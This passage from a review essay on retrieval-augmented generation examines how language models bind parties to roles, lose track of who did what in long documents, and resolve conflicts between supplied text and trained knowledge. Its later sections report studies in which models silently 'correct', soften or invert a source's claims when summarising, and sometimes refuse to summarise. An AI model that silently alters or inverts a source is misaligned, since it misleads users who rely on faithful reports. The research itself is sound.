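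Adding context can also make passages harder to tell apart. In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that late chunking generally helped searches across a collection but hurt searches within a single book. The average loss ranged from 4% to 53% across four embedding models. They attribute this to passages from the same document becoming more alike when each vector also reflects the rest of the document. If that is right, late chunking could be a poor choice for a long court judgment in which every passage concerns the same two companies and the user needs the passage that identifies which company took a particular action.

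Written context carries a different risk, because it can name the wrong party. Hou and Chen point out that putting an executive's name in front of a passage about someone else raises the passage's score for a question about that executive. They therefore penalised unsupported prefixes during training. In a manual audit of 200 passages, 4.5% of the prefixes contained a factual error, compared with 16% without the penalty. *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) describes replacing pronouns with names before indexing, which can also improve retrieval, but a wrong replacement likewise raises the passage's score for questions about the wrong person. If the altered text then goes to the language model as evidence, that evidence contains an error the system introduced.

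### Whether a good reader makes up for a poor search

A defender of grounding could reply that the order of the passages hardly matters, because if the search returns both the Halden and Morrow passages, the language model can work out which one answers the question. SwitchIR measures only which of two passages comes first, and a system that keeps the top ten will often keep both.

When there are only two such passages, a search that ignores direction can return both. But suppose the collection has ten reports of Morrow's past suits against Halden and one of Halden's suit against Morrow. If the search fills five places from these eleven more or less at random, it will include the relevant report only about five times in eleven. A larger shortlist would help, but it would also give the model more near-duplicates to sort through.

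In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) broke medical questions into parts and found that models overrode relevant evidence in 28.4% of cases, while retrieval found nothing relevant in only 7.0%. This seems to support the defender, but the measure of retrieval failure also depends on the model that answers. All three models used the same retriever, yet the failure rate was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini. Some of the "overridden" cases may be retrieval failures in which the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, and the model already knew it.

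Extra passages can also make the model that reads them less accurate, at least in older and smaller models. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), the small model Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time with only the correct passage, and 24.5% with 19 similar but unhelpful passages added. Replacing 15 of those with less similar ones raised the figure to 30.5%, so similarity caused part of the drop. Similar passages do more harm in longer contexts. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), as the share of such passages in the surrounding text rose from none to 80%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 89% to 84% in a context of about 4,000 tokens, and from 87% to 62.5% in one of about 128,000.

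Current frontier models are much better at reading comprehension and would presumably lose less accuracy. But many of the distractors in these tests were easier to dismiss than a passage with the roles reversed. The similar passages given to Phi-2, for example, did not contain the correct answer, whereas a report of Morrow's suit contains both names and the right verb. When distractors mislead a model, its answer can still look grounded. In the experiment reported in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), every wrong answer was a decoy value from the supplied text.

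The reply works best when a strong model gets a short list of passages that includes the right one. It doesn't work for lost referents, because even a perfect reader can't tell who "the company" is if nothing in the prompt identifies it.

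## How a model keeps track of which party did which act

The second premise is that the model correctly identifies who did what from the passage in its prompt. Leung and colleagues' system failed at this when it mixed up the defendants Ward and Ruiz. To keep two parties apart, a model depends on binding, its internal linking of each party to that party's acts and attributes in the text.

For a sentence like "Halden sued Morrow", binding has two parts. The model has to link Halden and Morrow to the same lawsuit, rather than to another suit in the document, or it makes a wrong-party error. It also has to register that Halden brought the suit, or it makes a role swap. Most research on binding is about the first part and tends to use test sentences like "Ann loves ale", where nobody could confuse the two roles.

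### Attention and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the mid-sized model Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector for "Halden" encodes little more than the word itself at the bottom of the stack, but higher up it can also encode information from the surrounding text.

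Attention moves information from one token to another. In most chatbots, the model compares each token only with earlier tokens and copies more information from those that match better. In "Halden sued Morrow", the vector for "Morrow" can therefore contain information about Halden and the suit, but the vector for "Halden" can't contain anything about Morrow. Each layer has several attention heads, which make this comparison in parallel for different kinds of match.

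To find out what a vector contains, researchers often run the model on two texts, copy a vector from one run into the other, and look at how the answer changes. This gives stronger evidence than a probe, a small classifier trained to extract information from the vectors, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

### Binding identifiers

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked them to name the city where one of the two lived. The models couldn't have learned the link between Alice and France in training, so they had to form it while processing the passage.

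Their proposal was that the model attaches the same tag, or binding identifier, to both members of a pair. It answers a question about Alice by finding the place that has Alice's tag. In their account the tag is itself a vector, which the model simply adds to the vector for the word:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the entity (Alice), $a$ is the attribute (France), $k$ is the number of the pair, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags for that pair.

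If this is right, swapping the tags on the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, even though the text has not changed. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. Before the swap, the model was right 99% of the time about the first person and 100% about the second. Afterwards, it was right 0% and 3% of the time. Swapping the tags on the people had a similar effect. Swapping both sets, which makes the pairs match again, brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%. Edits with random vectors barely changed accuracy.

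The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, though models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task. The experiment is good evidence that a model can link the right things, and that the link is separate from the words it connects.

A shared tag isn't enough to support a role claim, though. If the two companies in "Halden sued Morrow" have the same tag, so do the two in "Morrow sued Halden", so something else has to distinguish the party that sued.

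### Three ways to reach a fact

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments had two pairs to a passage. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to twenty groups, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models combine three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism finds the answer by its place in the list, such as the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism finds the clause that contains the word in the question.
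- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself, which an earlier step has already worked out.

In ordinary text all three lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to create a case where their answers would differ. They ran a model on the two prompts below and copied the vector for the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first.

| | Original text | Second text |
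|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

In the second text, the relevant clause is the second one, the name in the question is Ann, and the answer is "pie". If the copied vector encodes a position, the model looks in the second clause of the original text and answers "jam". If it encodes the name, the model looks for Ann and answers "ale". If it encodes a pointer to the answer word, the model finds that word and answers "pie". If the model answers "tea", the copied vector had no effect.

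A model that answers "pie" might just be repeating an answer it has already retrieved, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the pointer further by changing Ann's food in the second text to "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. The model didn't answer "cod" when they edited the vector at the lower layer, but it did when they made the same edit one layer higher. So the lower-layer vector contained a pointer, and that pointer had no target in the original text.

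The reflexive mechanism exists because a token can't encode information about later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the "tea" token comes after "Tim" and can encode that it belongs with Tim, so the lexical mechanism works for "What does Tim love?". The "Tim" token can't encode anything about tea, so the model needs the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?". Likewise, if a document says "Halden sued Morrow", the lexical mechanism works for "Whom did Halden sue?", but "Who sued Morrow?" requires the reflexive one.

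With twenty groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the model studied most closely. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses close to the one the positional signal indicated, as if the model had located roughly the right place in the list.

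They summarised this in a formula for the score of the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Each of the three terms represents one mechanism, and $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single clause. The positional term is a bell curve that also raises the scores of neighbouring clauses, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list. The formula scored 0.95 for agreement with the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50).

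The 20% figure describes a model whose signals the researchers had deliberately set against each other, so it does not measure the model's ordinary accuracy. When they made the positional signal agree with either of the others, the model consistently gave the right answer, and in one set of runs it answered 98% of questions correctly before any interference. The experiments suggest that if the sharper signals failed, a model reading a list of twenty settlements would probably match a company with the amount from a nearby settlement.

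Longer texts seem to weaken the sharper signals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. As the filler grew, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional signal became less precise. At the maximum length, almost no positional information remained for clauses in the first half of the list, except the first. The researchers suggest this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models do worse on information from the middle of a long input. The filler contained no names or facts that the model had to track, so a real document of that length would probably be harder.

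### Order of mention

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, followed the positional mechanism from the side of the question. Take a prompt with the facts "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear". Changing the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats also changes the vector for the last token of the prompt. Zhou's hypothesis is that this vector has a part that depends on the text and a part that depends only on whether the relevant fact came first, second or later:

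$$h(C,q)=c_C+a_p+\varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is the text, $q$ is the question, $p$ is the relevant fact's position in the order of mention, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. Asking about the second fact instead of the first therefore changes the vector by $a_2-a_1$, whatever the text is about. Zhou calls the average of this change over many texts the ordinal vector.

The hypothesis is easy to test. If it is correct, adding $a_2-a_1$ to a question about the first fact of a new list gives $c_C+a_1+(a_2-a_1)=c_C+a_2$, so the model should answer with the second fact. For example, if the list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", the model should answer a question about Petra with "amaranth".

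Zhou tested this on lists of four facts, with 12,288 cases for each of three models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model answered with the fact the edit was meant to select. For the second row, Zhou replaced the vector with the one the same model produces when it is actually asked the other question.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other texts | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
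| The model's own vector for the other question | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The comparison with random vectors leaves little doubt that order of mention matters in all three models, but the size of the effect varies. In Qwen, the ordinal vector has almost as much effect as actually changing the question, while in Llama it has well under half as much. Zhou's statement that models address facts by order of mention and not by name therefore fits Qwen best. The effect was also smaller (44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%) when the facts appeared in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between them.

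Another experiment separated the order of facts from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In 99.2% of such cases in Qwen, and 96.2% in each of the other models, the vector for a question about Carol was closer to the usual vector for a second fact than to the usual vector for a third. Changing the number of tokens between facts made much less difference than changing their order.

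This finding is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result that binding did not depend on position, if the tags reflect the order of facts and not their distance in tokens. Feng and Steinhardt moved the internal vectors of people and places to new positions after the model had tagged them, and the answers hardly changed. A tag can record that a fact came second and stay with that fact when its vectors are moved.

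In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses of later facts lay closer together, and the ordinal vector worked less well as the lists grew. In Qwen, its average success rate across all facts fell from 75.6% with four facts to 33.7% with eight. Zhou thinks this crowding may help explain why models are weaker on the middle of a long text, and acknowledges that models also rely on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms for long lists.

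### Telling the agent from the patient

Most of these experiments reveal little about role swaps because a swap would give an implausible answer, such as the apple eating Alice. One of Zhou's experiments tests role swaps better, using prompts that had three facts about six people, such as "Alice loves Bob", with one of five verbs (love, trust, help, visit and pay). The questions asked for either party, such as whom Alice loves or who loves Bob.

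In these prompts, the vector for the question depended on which fact and which role the question asked about. Fact and role together explained 82% of the variation in Qwen, 65% in Gemma and 70% in Llama, while the name in the question explained none. Adding a vector for a change of role made the models answer with the other party to the same fact in 52%, 65% and 34% of cases, respectively. The role vectors for different verbs also pointed in similar directions, so what a model learns about the two sides of "pay" seems to carry over to "trust".

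This is probably the most direct evidence that a model has a usable record of who did what to whom. However, the prompts were easy in one respect, because each person appeared in only one fact and so no name was the agent in one sentence and the patient in another. Halden's part in the news item is more complicated, since it is the agent of the lawsuit and Ortiz's report is about its conduct.

Repeated names did cause errors in another of Zhou's experiments, where each person ate one thing and carried another. Even without any edit, when asked what a person ate, Qwen answered with what that person was carrying in 6.4% of the cases in that part of the experiment. This kind of error merges two events by pairing the right person with the object of a different act.

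Denning and colleagues tested whether a model's representation of a whole sentence reflects the roles in it. They started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". For each, they wrote a passive with the same meaning, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and a version with the roles exchanged, "The author saved the lawyer". The sentences are reversible, so only the grammar shows who saved whom.

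They then measured the similarity of the resulting vectors in four older models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. In all four, the original sentence was closer to the version with swapped roles than to the passive with the same meaning. When 117 people rated the same kinds of pairs, the result was the opposite.

An average over a whole vector could hide a few components that do encode roles, so Denning and colleagues also looked for those. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They used a classifier to judge whether two sentences had the same agent and patient. Its accuracy was mostly below 60% with the models' vectors, compared with 50% for guessing, but reached 79% with the weights of a single attention head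 in BERT. In that head, the verb drew more heavily on the agent than on the patient in most of the constructions. They could analyse attention only in BERT, because tokens in the other three models can't draw on later ones.

BERT can evidently extract the roles, but they have little influence on the vector that represents the whole sentence. That matters a great deal for a search system that compares such vectors, as the poor results on reversed relations showed. It matters less for a model that answers questions, since it can attend to "lawyer" and "author" separately instead of relying on one summary of the sentence.

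The choice of models also limits what the findings show about current systems. Denning and colleagues wanted to know what word prediction alone teaches, so they excluded models further trained on human feedback, as nearly all chatbots are. Model size may matter too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identified individual neurons that respond selectively to agents. Neurons of this kind were necessary in small models but hindered large ones, which suggests that larger models represent agents differently.

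### The reversal curse

The better-known reversal curse resembles a role swap but has a different cause. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is the father of B" often can't answer "Whose son is B?" The reversal curse involves facts the model learned in training, whereas binding involves facts in the prompt, which the model represents only while it processes that prompt.

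In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. They were testing one possible explanation for the reversal curse, that models never learn that "father" and "son" are inverses. They gave the models a prompt containing a new fact about people who weren't in the training text, then had them complete the inverse statement. With enough training examples, the models did so correctly more than 95% of the time. When they had to answer a question instead of completing a sentence, accuracy reached about 85% and was still rising with more data.

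Although the models had evidently learned the inverse relation, they did much worse on facts from training when a question reversed the order in which the names had appeared. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to learning and generating text from left to right. Diffusion language models, which don't work in that order, showed no such drop.

The reversal curse is therefore an argument for grounding. A model that learned about the Halden suit in training might be able to name the company that Halden sued, but not the company that sued Morrow. It should be able to name both if the news item is in the prompt.

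### Short passages and long documents

In defense of the second premise, models hardly ever make these mistakes on short texts. In Zhou's test with short paragraphs, each stating four facts about four people, all three models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly before any edit. Qwen's mix-ups between eating and carrying came from prompts in which each name appeared twice. None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and the best current models are far more capable. A current chatbot given the Halden item and asked who sued whom will almost certainly answer correctly.

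In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on extracting facts from text, including relations between a subject and an object. GPT-4 distinguished subjects from objects better than GPT-3.5 did, but it was still sensitive to the order of the names, and Han and colleagues concluded that it needed to improve.

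Some short sentences still caused trouble after that. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) used sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which two people share one object at the end. The model can't complete either fact until it reaches "food", which it then has to link to both people at once. Lawyers and engineers often write such sentences, for example "Halden designed and Morrow built the pump".

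In the prompts, Alice prepares food and consumes drinks, while Bob consumes food and prepares drinks. A typical question was "What does Bob prepare?" Several large models did poorly on these questions, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the open models scored close to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly.

Bogdan and Lindsey base their explanation for the failures on probing Qwen3-32B with descriptions of eight characters. The vectors for one character's description also contained information about the previous character, in a separate form. The model used that extra information to work out who came after whom and to notice conflicting traits, but not to answer simple factual questions. It could not use a second set of facts on the same word the way it used the first. Newer models may avoid this limit, but nobody has shown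 how. The editing experiments require access to a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can do them only on open models.

Those two models succeeded, so the second premise probably holds for short passages. Long documents have more parties, more distance and more names that recur in different roles. There is less evidence on long documents, and most of it comes from smaller models.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many name-task pairs a model can hold. They listed the pairs, added some distracting tokens, and asked for the task that went with one name. Their measure was the number of pairs at which accuracy had fallen halfway from its single-pair level to chance. For a model that gets a single pair right 98% of the time, the halfway point is about 51%.

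Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, this number ranged from 3 to at least 24, the test's maximum. The median was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for newer ones. Size helped in some families but not in others. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6, although the largest was 29 times the size of the smallest. In OLMo 2, the only family where Ravulapalli and Chadha could check each stage, further training on instructions and human preferences made no difference. This is weak evidence that such training doesn't repair binding, though the measure is too coarse to detect small improvements.

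These limits probably don't apply directly to frontier models. A system that can work through a large software project would be unlikely to lose track of sixteen pairs. The task is also artificial, since a list of names and tasks has no grammar to help the model and no roles to swap. But the tested models became gradually less reliable as the list grew, rather than failing at a particular number of pairs, and that pattern probably does carry over.

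Models may also rely too much on position to handle long documents. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text relied mainly on position in lists of up to eight objects, and that training them on images as well made them match on content. Counting positions tends to fail when the input is longer than any in the training data.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a related failure in tests of software agents. Models from every family tested sometimes applied the right tool to the wrong thing, for example by emailing the wrong Alex, but they never chose the wrong tool. Some tasks were deliberately ambiguous, however, and picking the wrong Alex is a failure to identify a party. A model could make that mistake and still understand who wrote to whom.

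No published test seems to cover the case that matters most for grounding, in which a strong model has to say who did what to whom in a long document with dozens of similar parties. A good test would use something like a court file in which each company sues in some cases and defends in others. It would include questions about both who sued and who was sued in every case, vary the length of the file, and count answers that swap the two parties separately from other errors. The file would also need pronouns and labels such as "the respondent", which can refer to different companies in different places.

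Even a very low error rate would be worth measuring, because a long answer contains many role claims. If a model gets each claim right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, a summary with fifty role claims has no role errors about 95% of the time ($0.999^{50}\approx0.95$). With 99% accuracy per claim, that falls to about 61%. A few hundred short test questions would barely be enough to distinguish the two models.

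## When the document contradicts what the model already believes

The third premise in the case for grounding is that the model reports the roles in the document, not its prior belief about who acted. This is less likely to hold in a knowledge conflict, where the supplied text contradicts the model's prior knowledge. Often that knowledge is just out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina, the men's world football champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before the final will have learned that Argentina are the champions, and a report of the match will contradict this.

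Fouilhé and colleagues distinguish a conflict between a document and the model's beliefs from two other kinds. Documents can conflict with each other, as when two reports disagree about which company sued, and the model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, which shows up when rewording a question changes the answer. If two documents disagree, an answer that follows either one has some support, and a good answer reports both. The third premise is about the simpler case in which only the model's training contradicts the document.

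### Changing one fact in the passage

The standard experiment comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, and asked again. One passage originally had the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. In the altered version it declares war on Taiwan, and the question is whom the US fought in the First World War. "Taiwan" is then the faithful answer and "Germany" the factual one. They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

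$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that give the original name and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute. If a model answers "Germany" 20 times in 100, "Taiwan" 50 times and something else 30 times, its ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29.

The main model was T5, an early language model trained to answer questions from a single passage. After training on web search questions, it rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. After training on questions about news, it gave the original in up to 75%. The ratio rose with model size. But some of this came from the training set-up. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained to read many passages at once had a ratio below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another.

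In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran a similar experiment on six chatbots of the time, with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They also varied the size of the error, so that a name like Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the models adopted the document's answer in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases. The models did so less often when the error was larger, and more often when they had been less confident in their own answer.

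ClashEval counts those cases as failures because it tests factuality. The third premise depends on the opposite case, in which the document is right and the model's own answer is wrong. The models then kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time, although they gave a third answer another 6% to 17% of the time.

In both experiments, a model that falls back on its training usually produces a name or number that isn't in the passage. "Germany" no longer appears in the passage about Taiwan, so a simple text search would catch the error. But the search would miss the error if a model's training led it to answer "Morrow sued Halden", because both names are in the news item. So these experiments measure the kind of overriding that is easiest to catch.

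### One contradicting sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that later studies disagreed with each other because they put models in three different situations. In the first, the model receives only a contradicting document. In the second, it has already given its own answer. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

Jeripity Venkata tested this with 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, each paired with one sentence that gave a wrong answer. The wrong answers were chosen at random, and some were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

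The table shows the percentage of the time each model followed the false sentence. The first two columns of figures cover the 150 best-known facts, and the last two cover 100 facts of mixed popularity.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
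| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 100 | 50.6 |

Four of the five models nearly always followed the sentence when it came alone, even against well-known facts. They followed it less often if they had already answered the question in the conversation and then received the sentence as a new source contradicting their answer. In that case, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it about 95% of the time for the least-known facts, but about 71% of the time for the best-known. Someone who asks a question before attaching the document may therefore get an answer less faithful to it than someone who starts a new conversation with the document.

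These results support the third premise, since the questions about directors and authors are role claims and the false sentence names the wrong agent. But the conflicts were often weak. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no firm knowledge to override. A single blunt sentence also makes the faithful answer very clear.

According to Jeripity Venkata, a later study by Xie and colleagues found that models followed fluently written counter-evidence about 96% of the time, far more often than in the experiments with substituted names. The proposed explanation is that the fluent counter-evidence is coherent, whereas a passage with one name replaced still contains details that fit the original name, and the model can detect the mismatch.

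Fouilhé and colleagues varied coherence, which the three-regime experiment didn't, in 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When they replaced a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the passage's answer rose in every model, by a median of 0.19. Unrelated prose of the same length had no consistent effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

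Smaller models still often override altered passages. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on passages altered by substitution. The models gave only the passage's answer between 37% and 53% of the time. When the evidence appeared eight times instead of once, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49% to 74%.

These rates depend on the wording of the question as well as the model. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, rewording the question while keeping the same false sentence could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. In one model, replacing a plain question about a country's capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" was enough to cause such a shift. Larger models answered from memory more often, partly because the smaller ones had never learned some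 of the facts.

### Corrections nobody asked for

Models sometimes correct a source when asked to summarize it, even though a request for a summary doesn't pose a question they could answer from memory. In an example from *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher asks for a summary of a student's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary describes him as Chinese and places him in the right period, so the teacher never learns about the student's mistakes.

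Li, Zhang and colleagues altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and had eight models summarise them, rephrase them and answer questions about them. In summaries, GPT-4o restored the original name in about 5% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so about half as often. The summaries left out most of the altered names, so the rate among those they included must have been higher. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names in the first quarter of a text but only 1% of those in the last quarter, perhaps because Wikipedia articles begin with the best-known facts about their subject. Some corrections may also have come from clues elsewhere in the article rather than from memory.

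An error rate of a few per cent can be worse than it sounds, because the errors occur where the document contains something the model's training didn't lead it to expect. Such information is often the reason for consulting a document.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, expected to find a similar effect and found almost none. They gave nine open models short lists of statements in the form subject, predicate, object, and asked for the same content in ordinary sentences. (The Halden lawsuit would be "Halden | sued | Morrow".) Some lists contained true facts from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia, some had the names or dates replaced with real ones from elsewhere, and some had invented ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for faithfulness was 4.49 for true lists and 4.44 for false ones. (A less reliable LLM judge put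 the gap three to four times higher, so the choice of judge can make a conflict look stronger than it is.)

They also counted sentences that reversed the direction of a relation, which comes closer than the other experiments to measuring role swaps under conflict. The models had separately classified each list as true, false or fictional, and disbelief had at most a small effect on how often they reversed a relation. In the largest models, reversals occurred in 0.4% of outputs for lists the model had judged true and 0.8% for lists it had judged false. The rate was the same for true and false lists in medium-sized models (1.3%) and in small ones (2.9%).

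However, even the best models classified only slightly more than half of the lists correctly, compared with a third by guessing. Many facts were too obscure for a false list to conflict strongly with what the model believed. When a model did know a fact, it sometimes overrode the list. Llama 4 Scout, for example, dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, although its input had 2013 and its instructions were to preserve every value exactly. The false lists also came from random replacements, so they didn't test what happens when a model knows that A sued B but its input has B suing A.

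### Alignment training and silent changes

Models can also change a source because of what it asserts about sensitive subjects. Alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm, rewards it for not spreading dangerous falsehoods. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether this makes models less faithful when their task is only to summarise. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made the opposite claim. The main measure was the difference in how often a summary was faithful:

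$$\text{FaithGap}=\text{FaithRate(accepted claim)}-\text{FaithRate(opposite claim)}$$

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it separately noted disagreement. A model that reported the accepted claim faithfully 99% of the time and the opposite one 67% of the time would have a gap of 32 percentage points.

Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 points in a model without safety training to 32.3 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models generally had larger gaps. The gap was near zero for political and moral questions and other subjects on which the models had no confident view. Asking a model to reason before summarising often widened the gap, from 26 points to 41 in Llama 3.1 70B.

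The models also differed in how they departed from the source. Some refused to summarise it, which a user would at least notice. Others softened the claim, changing "confirmed" to "alleges". The worst outcome was inversion, where the summary stated the opposite of the source's claim without warning. Zahraei and colleagues measured faithfulness and inversion in successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After training on example answers, it was faithful on 91% of the documents about safety and social topics and inverted the claim in 6%. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, it was faithful on 36% and inverted the claim in 47%.

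Their intervention suggests that safety training explains only part of this. They trained a smaller model with and without the safety data. Removing the data raised faithfulness on the sensitive topics by 7.5 points after DPO, but reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2. On ordinary factual subjects, the gap seems to come mainly from the model's knowledge.

The test documents were also unusually assertive. Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly, the models were unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts. Most often they softened the claims, and silent inversion almost disappeared.

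Most of these claims are about science or health and don't accuse anyone, so the results may not carry over to role claims. Softening seems the most likely failure to carry over. If a court's judgment states that a company falsified its records and the model writes in its summary that the company "allegedly" did so, the model has turned a finding into an accusation. This is the reverse of reporting an allegation as fact, and a model trained to be careful about accusing people might do it often.

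### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Some attention heads specialise in copying text from the prompt. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, switched off up to 100 of these retrieval heads in Llama 2 and measured how much of its long answers the supplied documents supported. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure fell from 80.1% to 35.6%. Switching off other heads at random made no significant difference, so faithful answers evidently depend on a small part of the model.

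*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) introduced a simple account of what happens when the copied text and the model's memory disagree. In this account, context heads promote the answer in the prompt and memory heads promote the answer from training. Removing some heads of one kind should then make the other kind's answer more likely.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's function can change with the form of the prompt. They gave the small model Gemma 2B false statements about capital cities, either as a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph. Removing one particular head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 in the single-sentence case and lowered it by 0.17 in the paragraph case, so the head had been suppressing that answer in the first case and supporting it in the second. Two of the four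 most influential heads they examined reversed their effect in this way.

Removing more heads didn't reliably help either. With coherent paragraphs, the probability of the memorised answer started at 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when Li, Chen and Tong removed the single most effective head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but fell back to 0.14 with the top ten. They suggest that a head's function depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so removing one head can change what later heads do.

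Lou and colleagues had more success with the residual stream, the running total to which all the heads contribute. They took questions that a model answered correctly alone and incorrectly after a false passage, and averaged the vector for the last token in each condition. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $v$, which they then added to the vector $h$ for new questions:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{question alone}}-\bar h_{\text{with passage}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

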